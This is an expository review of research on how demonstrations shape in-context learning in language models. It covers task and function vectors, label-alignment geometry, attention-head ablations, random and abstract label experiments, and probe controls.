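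The vectors also seem to depend on the format of the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal. A vector for the abstract idea "opposite" should hardly change between the two formats, but a vector that steers toward a certain kind of answer should change, because a multiple-choice answer may be only a letter. The researchers also found vectors that represent a concept more stably across formats, but these came from different attention heads than the ones that drive performance.

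The phrase "a signal toward the answer words" is therefore accurate only if it covers what the later layers do with the vector. The vector starts a computation that produces the answer words, but it may not resemble them when it first appears.

### Separability and alignment

For classification tasks, Yang and colleagues turned the idea into geometry in their work on attention heads and task vectors. Suppose a task has two labels, A and B, and h₁ to hₙ are the final hidden states for n queries. Choose a direction u and draw a boundary through the origin at right angles to it. Then guess A for every state on the side that u points to and B for every state on the other. S(u) is the share of correct guesses. The best direction is u*, and its share of correct guesses, S*, is the maximum separability of the states. Their theorem says that open-ended accuracy can't exceed it:

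$$\text{Acc} \le S^* = \max_{\|u\|=1} S(u)$$

Accuracy equals S* if two conditions hold:

$$\max_{v \notin \{A,B\}} E_v\cdot h_i < \max(E_A\cdot h_i,\ E_B\cdot h_i)\ \text{ for all } i, \qquad \frac{E_A-E_B}{\|E_A-E_B\|} = u^*$$

where E_v is the unembedding row of token v. In words, no token outside the label set may win, and the direction that best separates the queries must match the difference between the rows of the two label words. Yang and colleagues call these output alignment and directional alignment.

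A query with label A counts as correct only if A outscores every other token, including B, so (E_A − E_B) · h must be positive. For a query with label B, it must be negative. This is the same as classifying queries with a boundary whose direction is E_A − E_B, so the accuracy of the best direction is an upper bound. If "President" has the highest score on some queries, accuracy falls even lower.

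A model can answer wrongly even when its states are perfectly separable. In an example with four invented people, the first coordinate of each person's state stands for fame and the second for sex. E_Male − E_Female points along (1, 1), so the model scores "Male" above "Female" whenever the coordinates add up to more than zero.

| Person | State | Sum | Second coordinate × 5 | Sum | First coordinate ÷ 5 | Sum |
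|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (5, 1) | 6 | (5, 5) | 10 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Man | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 5) | 6 | (0.2, 1) | 1.2 |
| Woman | (4, −1) | 3 | (4, −5) | −1 | (0.8, −1) | −0.2 |
| Woman | (2, −1) | 1 | (2, −5) | −3 | (0.4, −1) | −0.6 |

The second coordinate alone separates men from women, so S* is 1 throughout. But in the original states, fame outweighs this difference, and the model classifies everyone as male. Multiplying the second coordinate by five corrects both errors, and so does dividing the first by five. The two sets of corrected states differ only in scale. So although an added signal should raise alignment, a rise in alignment doesn't rule out removal.

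Yang and colleagues compared zero-shot and 8-shot states at each layer of seven models, reporting mainly on Llama 2 70B. They used six datasets, some for sorting texts and some for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because nobody can try every direction, they estimated separability by training a linear classifier on some of the states and testing it on the rest. Their measures of directional alignment included how much of the variance lies along the label difference and how far apart the two groups of queries are in that direction.

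Demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points on average across the datasets. They changed the separability scores little but raised the alignment measures much more. Without demonstrations, the model already distinguished positive reviews from negative ones in a way that a linear classifier could detect, but this distinction did not point toward the right answer words.

Part of the 80-point gain comes from open-ended scoring. A gain that large means zero-shot accuracy was at most 20%, well below the roughly 39% that random guessing among the permitted labels would give on these six datasets, so the first condition of the theorem must often have failed. The second condition also failed, because the zero-shot states varied little along the label difference and the two groups overlapped in that direction. This second failure would have lowered accuracy even for a model restricted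 to the permitted labels.

With demonstrations, separability rose in the early layers and levelled off, and then all the measures of directional alignment rose sharply. This rise in alignment was much weaker in zero-shot runs. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment, and so did choosing demonstrations that resembled the query. Replacing the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#" lowered accuracy and flattened the late rise in alignment. This fits the idea that examples work partly by pointing the state toward words whose meaning suits the task.

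On SST-2, the main directions of the states at layer 20 decoded to irrelevant tokens, but at layer 21 the answer word "negative" was the second most probable token. In most of the following layers, directions related to the labels carried over from one layer to the next, while unrelated ones faded. In the last few layers this pattern reversed, and output alignment fell slightly.

Unrelated directions fade, as the removal view predicts, and Yang and colleagues treat this fading as part of how alignment improves. They also sped it up by reducing the few-shot states to their ten directions of greatest variance and feeding the result straight into the unembedding, which raised accuracy by more than 10% at some layers. Unlike the low-rank filter, this procedure requires no training on labelled examples. The gain shows that few-shot states in the middle of the network still contain material that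 interferes with the answer.

Ablations linked the two steps to different attention heads. When Yang and colleagues ablated the top 10% of induction heads, accuracy dropped from 80.57% to 2.50%. Separability stayed largely intact, but alignment fell sharply. Ablating previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, reduced accuracy to 33.11%, and separability declined the most. Ablating the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79.13%. Adding induction-head outputs from few-shot runs to zero-shot states raised accuracy substantially. This would explain why function vectors, which also consist of head outputs, work so well.

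### Heads that name the options and heads that choose

A head that copies the labels of the demonstrations will tend to promote all of them, whether or not they suit the query. Yang, Cho and Inoue therefore score each head on two separate abilities. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible labels, and task learning means working out which of them goes with the query. Let a be a head's output at the last token, y* the correct label, and P the projection onto the subspace that the unembedding rows of the demonstrated labels span. The scores are

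$$\text{recognition} = \|P a\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{average}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a\cdot(E_{y^*}-E_{y'})}{\|P a\|}$$

The first measures how much of the output lies in the label subspace, and the second measures how strongly that part favours the correct label over the others. In an invented three-dimensional example, suppose the rows of "Male" and "Female" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third dimension covers everything else, and the correct answer is "Male".

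| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0.5) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 2) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The head in the top row makes both labels more likely, so it can displace "President" but can't separate "Male" from "Female". The other head writes mostly outside the label subspace, but its small contribution within the subspace favours "Male". The recognition score is a length, so it doesn't show whether a head promotes the labels or suppresses them. A head with the output (−2, −2, 0.5), which pushes both labels down, would also score 2.83. Only an experiment can show whether the high-scoring heads promote the labels.

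The main experiments used Llama 3 8B with eight demonstrations on seven classification datasets. Yang, Cho and Inoue ablated the top 3% of heads by each score and measured accuracy and the share of answers in the label set. Removing the recognition heads cut this share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also collapsed. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%, so the model still mostly gave a permitted label, but more often the wrong one.

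The first result is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects recognition heads for writing in the directions of the label words. But it does show that a small fraction of the heads accounts for most of the effect and that, on balance, they push the output toward the labels. The result for the learning heads is more informative, because if examples only indicated which words to use, no group of heads should disrupt the choice between labels while leaving the set of labels mostly intact.

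The researchers changed the prompts in two ways to test whether the two abilities can fail separately. In one, they scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, turning "I like it" into "tkl iieI", but kept the labels. The demonstrations then gave no usable evidence about which text gets which label. Removing the learning heads barely affected performance, while removing the recognition heads still severely reduced it. In the other, they kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". Removing the recognition heads then had little effect, while removing the learning heads reduced performance as before.

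They attribute the second case to the new label set, to which the original recognition heads no longer apply. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with another of their findings, that recognition heads overlap more across datasets than learning heads do and seem to be general-purpose. If the same heads work for datasets with quite different labels, one might expect them to work for "0" and "1" too. Perhaps they generalize only across labels whose meaning fits the task.

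Induction heads were mostly recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition but only at about the top 50% for learning. Recognition heads attend more to the labels of the demonstrations, while learning heads attend more to the query.

### Steering with each kind of head

Yang, Cho and Inoue next added head outputs from few-shot runs to zero-shot states, much as Todd and colleagues had done. In classification, vectors from recognition heads consistently restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, while vectors from learning heads had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that a zero-shot classification prompt mainly lacks a signal toward the label words. With that signal, the model can usually choose among them using what it already represents about the query.

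The order reversed when the model had to write a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words. Another language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10 for sentiment and coherence, and vectors from learning heads improved the ratings significantly more than those from recognition heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue point out that a review has no fixed set of labels, so success depends less on recognizing the options. The prompt also asks outright for a positive or negative review, which may matter because it leaves little about the task to recognize. The test was fairly simple, and a GPT model wrote the example reviews, but the result suggests that the push toward answer words is especially important when there is a short list of them.

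They also measured how each kind of vector changes a hidden state. Recognition outputs bring the state closer to the label subspace. Learning outputs hardly do that, but they turn the state toward the correct label within the subspace. In the running example, a recognition output would move the state from "President" toward both "Male" and "Female", and a learning output would turn it from "Female" to "Male".

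### A signal that appears when an answer is due

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the signal from demonstrations grows unevenly as the model reads. They tested Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts that alternate between lines starting with "Q:" and "A:". At each of the fixed tokens in this format, they took the hidden state, inserted it at the same place in a zero-shot prompt, and checked whether the model performed the task.

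In most tasks it worked only at the colon after "A", the last token before the answer. States from the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" and the line break restored almost nothing. Yet a linear classifier could identify the prompt's task, out of 14, almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary may explain some of that accuracy, but it remained high for a group of tasks that share their vocabulary.

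So a state can encode which task is being done without being able to make the model perform it. The removal view starts from the observation that the needed information is already in the state, but these experiments show that such information can be present without affecting the answer. The signal that does affect the answer appears where the model needs it, fades, and has to form again at the next colon. The separation isn't absolute, because when Li and colleagues moved states from other tokens to the last colon, some of those states partly restored the task.

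More demonstrations improved the signal. The researchers extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples. For 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy, and the gains roughly tracked the model's own improvement. In the Gemma models, the vectors also tended to vary less and become shorter with more examples, so a better signal isn't necessarily a larger one. Some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed the opposite trend.

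The two exceptions were counting tasks, such as counting the fruits among three words. The models clearly learned these tasks from the examples, but vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of the models' few-shot accuracy. The method also worked less well for longer answers. When the model had to perform different tasks on several words in a row, the vector from the colon often supported only the first task, and representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. Li and colleagues note that they intervened at a single token and layer, so they may have missed representations spread over several tokens or layers.

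### From a fixed vector to a map

Counting and multi-part answers hint that one vector, inserted at one place, can't contain everything that examples contribute. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, worked out exactly what demonstrations do to the output of an attention head. The weights that a head gives to tokens add up to one. Split the head's output, u, into a part from the demonstrations, b, and a part from everything else. If w is the share of attention that goes to everything else, then

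$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where u′ is the output the head would have if it ignored the demonstrations and spread all its attention over the remaining tokens. For example, a head that gives 70% of its attention to demonstrations has w = 0.3. It keeps 30% of what it would otherwise have read from the query and adds what it reads from the examples.

The equation holds for every head and every prompt, and it includes both views. Demonstrations add a term, and they also shrink the query's contribution because attention is limited. Within a head, this shrinking isn't selective, since w scales all of u′, but different heads can have different values of w. The equation also describes only one layer at a time. The states that produce u′ have already passed through earlier layers that could attend to the demonstrations, so u′ isn't the head's zero-shot output.

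A task operator is the full set of these values, averaged over 32 prompts. Xiong and colleagues apply it at every layer of zero-shot runs, at the fixed words of the prompt, the query and the generated answer. The values are the same for every query, but their effect depends on the input because w multiplies what the head is currently computing. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3 8B, with eight demonstrations as the source for every method.

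| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.00 | 49.22 | 36.72 | 67.19 | 68.75 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.00 | 9.38 | 21.09 | 60.16 | 67.19 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.00 | 9.38 | 57.03 | 65.62 | 76.56 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.76 | 73.69 | 63.61 | 78.62 | 90.75 |

Fixed vectors do reasonably well on translation but poorly on reversal, where the answer depends on every element of the input. The operator comes close to few-shot accuracy on both. When Xiong and colleagues left out the query's positions in the smaller Qwen3 4B, the operator's accuracy on reversal dropped from 39.06% to 8.59%, while its accuracy on translation stayed at 67.19%. Where demonstrations helped little, as with the two Llama models on harder mathematics problems, the operator did not help, as expected of a faithful copy of their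 effect.

They also tested the two parts of the equation separately on Qwen3 4B, only at the fixed words of the prompt, refitting each part to work as well as possible alone. On all five language and sequence tasks, scaling alone and addition alone both scored 0%, while the two together reached 67.19% on translation and 100% on converting text to capitals. On the school mathematics problems, scaling alone did about as well as both together (79.83% against 79.61%), and addition alone lowered accuracy from the zero-shot figure of 74.53% to 34.87%.

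Adding a signal can work without scaling. A function vector is only added, and with it the same model converted 94.53% of the inputs to capitals correctly. The difference between it and the addition-only operator is probably in how much is added and where. A function vector comes from a few chosen heads and is added at one layer, whereas the addition-only operator acts on every head in every layer without scaling down what is already there.

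## The view that examples teach a mapping the model did not have in place

A task vector shows that a model can compress what the demonstrations contribute, but not whether the model already knew the task. Film reviews and capital cities are common in training text, so a prompt may only need to trigger a familiar task. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth took private messages between two of them, labelled each with its author, and asked language models to attribute further messages. No training text could have linked these two people to their private writing habits, so recall of a familiar task can't fully explain success here. All but one of the models did better than random guessing, and the LLaMA 2 models improved as the number of demonstrations grew.

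This kind of task is the best argument for the third view, that a model learns from the demonstrations which input gets which label. Training may have taught a model that people differ in punctuation or sentence length, but only the pairs of message and name show which habits belong to which person. If the names were shuffled, the prompt would still show that the task is about authorship, but the model would have no basis for choosing between the two people.

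### What random labels cost

The dispute began when Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried this kind of shuffling on ordinary tasks and found that it did little harm. They gave models 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted set. Using restricted scoring, they tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In some settings, demonstrations with only wrong labels preserved more than 90% of the gain from correct ones.

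Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the set of labels, the kind of input and the format, and that the model gets the link between input and label from somewhere other than the pairs. They also note that several of their models hardly beat random guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, which left little room for random labels to lower the scores.

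Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences between datasets. They varied the share s of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the accuracy y:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to whether the labels are correct. In their set-up it averaged about 0.31 over 17 classification datasets, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest slope was on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Slopes below 0.1 occurred on datasets where the models struggled to do the task at all.

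Some of the sensitivity may come from label frequency. If one label is much more common than the other, corrupting the labels also changes how often each appears in the prompt, and models tend to favour frequent labels. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. The slope fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

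Kossen, Gal and Rainforth added that accuracy is too coarse a measure. If random labels lower the probability of the right label from 0.95 to 0.55 on a two-label task, the model's answer still counts as correct. They therefore measured the log probability of the right label, which in this example falls from −0.05 to −0.60. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. For LLaMA 2 70B, random labels lowered the average log probability on every task, by 0.51 on SST-2 and by 0.80 on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. A loss of 0.51 means the probability of the right label typically shrinks to about 60% of what it was.

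Random labels did more damage when there were more demonstrations and when the model was larger. This helps explain the earlier result from Min and colleagues, who used 16 demonstrations and had only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. But as Kossen and colleagues point out, a capable model might detect that the labels are random and imitate that. Its predictions would then become less certain even on a task it could already do perfectly well. A drop in performance under random labels therefore shows that the pairs influence the model, but not that the model needed them to learn the mapping.

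Cho and colleagues repeated the random-label test with eight demonstrations and open-ended scoring. Average accuracy over six datasets fell from 71.03% to 64.31% for Llama 3.2-1B and from 77.64% to 61.07% for Llama 3-8B. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each dataset and the accuracy expected from random guessing among the permitted labels.

| Dataset | Guessing | 1B, correct labels | 1B, random labels | 8B, correct labels | 8B, random labels |
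|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 50 | 90.23 | 88.77 | 93.07 | 83.89 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50 | 87.40 | 77.44 | 91.31 | 82.71 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 20 | 42.19 | 37.60 | 45.31 | 40.23 |
| FP (financial news) | 33 | 73.14 | 65.04 | 82.71 | 57.03 |
| AG News (topics) | 25 | 71.78 | 66.21 | 75.59 | 48.73 |
| Subjective (opinion or fact) | 50 | 61.43 | 50.78 | 77.83 | 53.81 |

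With random labels, both models lose fairly little accuracy on the film review tasks but fall close to chance on Subjective. Random labels still show both permitted words, so correctly labeled demonstrations must do more on Subjective than supply the vocabulary.

The overall loss looks larger or smaller depending on the baseline. Yoo and colleagues divide the gap between correct and random labels by the gap between correct labels and no demonstrations. By this ratio, correct pairing accounts for only 10% of the gain for the 1B model and 24% for the 8B model. But open-ended scoring makes the baseline without demonstrations very low, which inflates the total gain. Random guessing would average 38% on these datasets, and if only the gain above that level is counted, the shares rise to 20% and 42%.

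Cho and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker removal, but the lower eccentricity they cite comes from the 1B model on MR, where accuracy fell by less than two points. That is weak evidence about Subjective or AG News, where a model might lack part of the mapping. Random labels should lower accuracy under both explanations, so this test can't distinguish between them.

### Labels without a meaning of their own

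When the labels in the demonstrations are random, a model can still use what it knows about the word "positive". Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing any wording that described the task. They also randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt, so 0 might mean "negative" in one prompt and "positive" in the next.

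In their terms, a model that relies on task recognition alone can do without the pairs:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The comparison is between a model that has the input-label pairs and one that has only a collection of inputs and a collection of labels. Random labels test only task recognition. Abstract labels require task learning, because only the pairs show what each symbol stands for.

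The tests covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, but performance hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations. With abstract labels, performance rose steeply as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones. Performance improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

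These models are old, but later papers still use the distinction. Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for attention heads responsible for each ability. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

Results with abstract labels are good evidence that models use the input-label pairs, but a model may have little to learn from those pairs. Two symbols can stand for two labels in only two ways, so a model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones needs just one bit of information from the prompt. Four labels allow 24 assignments, which is still less than five bits. The model can learn the harder part, telling the inputs apart, entirely in training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may map the patterns in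 the prompt back to concepts it already knows, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

### When the examples contradict what the model knows

A harder test reverses the labels, so that every good review is "negative" and every bad one "positive", and the model has to go against the usual meaning of the words. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tried this on models from the GPT-3 and PaLM families, among others. Small models kept answering according to the usual meaning, while large ones could follow the demonstrations. The ability to use unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" also appeared mainly in large models. Training models to follow instructions improved their use of new mappings, but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings even more.

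Kossen, Gal and Rainforth dispute both halves of the claim about size. In their experiments, small models also changed their answers when the labels were reversed, and large models did not fully overcome their training. Accuracy with reversed labels was clearly above chance, but the models remained much less certain than with normal labels, and this gap had stopped shrinking by the time the prompt was full. Telling the model about the reversal helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. The models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than normal labels but faster than reversed ones, and equally well whichever way the labels were assigned.

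The order of the demonstrations also mattered. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth gave the models equal numbers of normal and reversed demonstrations, switching from one to the other halfway through. The models leaned toward whichever mapping came last, whereas an ideal learner would have treated both halves alike. In these models, then, examples could shift a mapping acquired in training without replacing it.

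More recently, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that examples can overcome training habits, though in a different sense. They tested models that process images as well as text. Such a model often answers "2" when asked to count the visible legs in a picture of a three-legged peacock. The demonstrations were pictures of other animals with the correct counts, some of them also unusual. Four further tasks concerned colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. The usual answer was right for 650 of the test images and wrong for 510.

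With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on the unusual images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, both groups should have gained about equally. However, accuracy on the ordinary images was already near its ceiling, so it had less room to improve.

The models probably did not learn a new mapping here, since the number of legs is visible in the image and the models can count to three. In one experiment without demonstrations, Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the image representation that suggested the usual answer, such as those that decoded to "peacock". This raised the counting accuracy of Google's Gemma-4 31B from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of random parts helped less. Like the low-rank filter, this result shows that a model can have what it needs and still give the wrong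 answer.

Examples helped much less when the models were weak at the skill itself. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task where knowledge about animals could not mislead them. Demonstrations did not reliably help, and for some numbers, such as 10 and 15, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. The researchers conclude that examples can bring out a reliable ability that a habit suppresses but do not consistently strengthen a weak one. A model that overcomes a habit after seeing examples has therefore not necessarily learned a mapping from its prompt.

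### New tasks from familiar parts

The view that demonstrations only select what a model already knows could still explain the results with abstract labels. The new task might be a new sequence of tasks the model already knows, with the demonstrations picking out that sequence. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) call this the structured task hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*.

If one task turns a query p into an intermediate answer r̃ and another turns r̃ into the final answer r, the combined task gives

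$$\rho_{\text{new}}(r \mid p) = \sum_{\tilde r} \rho_1(r \mid \tilde r)\,\rho_2(\tilde r \mid p)$$

Suppose the demonstrations in a prompt label men "foo" and women "bar". The model already knows how to state a person's sex, and for "Donald Trump" it gives "Male" a probability of 0.95 and "Female" 0.05. From the demonstrations, it learns to map "Male" to "foo" with probability 0.9 and "Female" to "foo" with probability 0.1. The probability of "foo" is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The model has learned to pair "Male" with "foo", but it needed no new knowledge about people.

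Li and colleagues tested this against two rival ideas, using LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on customer reviews, SST-2 and AG News. One is that models choose from a fixed stock of complete tasks. To test it, they replaced the labels with ones that training text would hardly ever have paired with such inputs. The 70B model scored near chance with few demonstrations, but with 32 its average macro F1, which gives each label equal weight, was above 80%. This is strong evidence against the idea.

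The other rival explanation is that models acquire a general learning procedure in training and apply it to whatever the prompt contains. The researchers argue that such a procedure should work just as well if the labels stay the same and a fixed rule alters the inputs. But on altered inputs the 70B model stayed near or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. A simple classifier based only on token counts, trained on the same demonstrations, scored around 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

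The comparison is not decisive because the two tasks are not equally hard. Altered labels require the model to learn only a handful of new links, while altered inputs take away what it knows about the words in every review. Even the classifier leads by only nine points, which shows how little the demonstrations reveal about the replacement words. The failure on altered inputs rules out a procedure that learns from scratch as well as the classifier does, but not one that learns new mappings between familiar features and labels, which the messages between two researchers seem to require.

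The structured hypothesis could still explain part of the model's success on that task. The model might combine a way of judging style that it already knows with a new link from each style to a name. But its training doesn't establish which style belongs to which person, so the link has to come from the demonstrations. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here, because those who favour selection would describe this as composing a task and those who favour learning would describe it as learning a mapping.

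### Rules that exist only in the prompt

*Beyond Prediction* comes closer to a real test because its rules leave the model far more to learn than which of two symbols means "positive". Each input lists seven or eight attributes, each with the value low, medium or high. A hidden rule determines the label from a few of these attributes. One rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. Other rules require at least one condition, or at least a certain number of conditions, to hold.

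A rule that requires three conditions at once uses three of the seven attributes, which can be chosen in 35 ways. Each condition can allow one or two of its attribute's three values, so it has six possible forms. That gives 35 × 6³ = 7,560 possible rules. Identifying one of them takes about 13 bits, and the model's training doesn't indicate which one applies. The prompts contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify the rule uniquely.

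Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled new inputs correctly between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the type of rule. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models had taken something about the mapping from the prompt. However, they almost always failed when asked to state the rule. None of them ever named exactly the right set of attributes, and they typically listed nearly all of them. Applying their stated rules was only 50% to 63% accurate, and gave wrong labels for about a third of the inputs that the models had labelled correctly when answering directly.

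Neither this gap nor the models' accuracy shows whether they had a rule internally, because *Beyond Prediction* measures answers and stated rules, not hidden states. A person can follow a pattern without being able to describe it, and the models might have done the same. They might instead have copied the labels of the demonstrations most similar to each new input, which would often be right without any knowledge of which attributes matter.

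A further experiment shows that stating a rule and applying it are only loosely connected abilities. After researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only to state the rules, it recovered 96% of them from the demonstrations, but its accuracy in labelling new inputs fell from 64% to 50%. Training it on both abilities together raised these figures to 97% and 98%, respectively. These gains came from changing the model's weights, so they show what a model can learn to do with demonstrations but not what demonstrations do without that training.

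These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models choose from a list of finished tasks, but they are compatible with the structured hypothesis. Comparing values and combining conditions with "and" or "or" are familiar operations, and with enough such parts, almost any rule can be described as a combination of known tasks. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to fix the list of parts and the maximum length of a combination in advance. They would then need to find a task outside those limits that a model learns from correct pairs but not from shuffled ones. Models would have provided this kind of evidence if they had succeeded with the altered inputs, or if demonstrations had made their unreliable counting of 15 shapes reliable, but they failed in both experiments.

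## Does the state hold the task, or does the probe supply it?

The removal view holds only if the zero-shot state already contains the answer. Its main evidence comes from the low-rank filter, which Cho and colleagues trained on 2,048 labelled examples. A sceptic can object that the filter learned the task from those labels instead of finding it in the state.

The filter has far more parameters than it needs to memorize the training set. Each state of Llama 3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, so a rank-2 filter has 4,096 weights in its encoder and 4,096 in its decoder, plus two constants in the encoder. A linear classifier with only 2,048 weights and one constant can fit any assignment of two labels to 2,048 states, unless the states line up in some special way. Accuracy on the training reviews therefore can't show whether the state holds the task or the filter supplies it.

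Accuracy on the 512 new reviews is better evidence, because a filter that had only memorized its training examples would do no better there than guessing. That accuracy should be compared with guessing rather than with the unfiltered model's 4.49% on SST-2, because the constants allow the filter to write the same vector for every review. If that vector made the model answer "positive" every time, accuracy would rise to about 50% without any information from the state. The filter that Cho and colleagues retrained to answer "A" and "B" reached 88%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

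A subtler objection is that the filter may have picked up a pattern that correlates with sentiment but that the model never uses. Its decoder, trained to produce the label words, may have learned to map this pattern to the answer. The layers above the filter are frozen but nonlinear, so together with the filter they form a more flexible classifier than two matrices would on their own.

Labels alone don't guarantee success, though. When the task was to name a country's capital, no filter of any rank did better than the unfiltered model. This suggests that the filter can't supply missing facts, but it might still learn a simple distinction, such as whether a review is positive. Words of praise recur across reviews, whereas knowing the capital of France doesn't help with naming the capital of Peru.

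### Decodable, used, or one task among many

"The state holds the task" can mean that the label is decodable from the state. To show this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, and test it on new queries. Decodability is a modest claim because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a state that preserves its input completely, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

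Saying that a state holds the task can also mean that the model uses the decodable feature when it answers. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists whether models use such features among the long-running disputes about probes. A state might encode the length of a person's name perfectly without the length affecting whether the model answers "Male". To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by changing or deleting it and see whether the answer changes as expected.

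The "Donald Trump" example also requires one state to hold the answers to several tasks at once. A single filter, however accurate, can't show this, so we need several filters, each trained for a different task on the same queries.

### Random labels and random weights

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for decodability. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 types, such as noun or verb, each word in a sentence belonged to. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

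| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the large one with a hidden layer does almost as well on random tags, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Forcing the information through ten numbers made both kinds of probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports using low-rank filters, but the usual filter is less restrictive for its task. It passes eight numbers for two labels, where one would be enough, whereas the probes had ten for 45 tags.

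Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). So the layers where a filter works best may not be the ones that represent the task best.

Shuffling the labels would be a weak control for the filter. Random tags for words are learnable because the same words recur in the test set, but whole reviews do not recur, so even a very powerful filter trained on shuffled labels would get about half of the new reviews right. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar result on a task with two equally likely answers, where probes trained on labels shuffled across sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect. This shows that the real labels follow a pattern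 that carries over to new inputs, which nobody doubts for film reviews.

A more revealing control would give every word a random label and then label each review by its last word. If a filter could make the model answer "positive" and "negative" by this arbitrary rule, it could probably connect almost any decodable feature to the answer words, and its success with sentiment would be weaker evidence that the state holds the task. Failure would strengthen that evidence. Cho and colleagues do not report a control with random labels.

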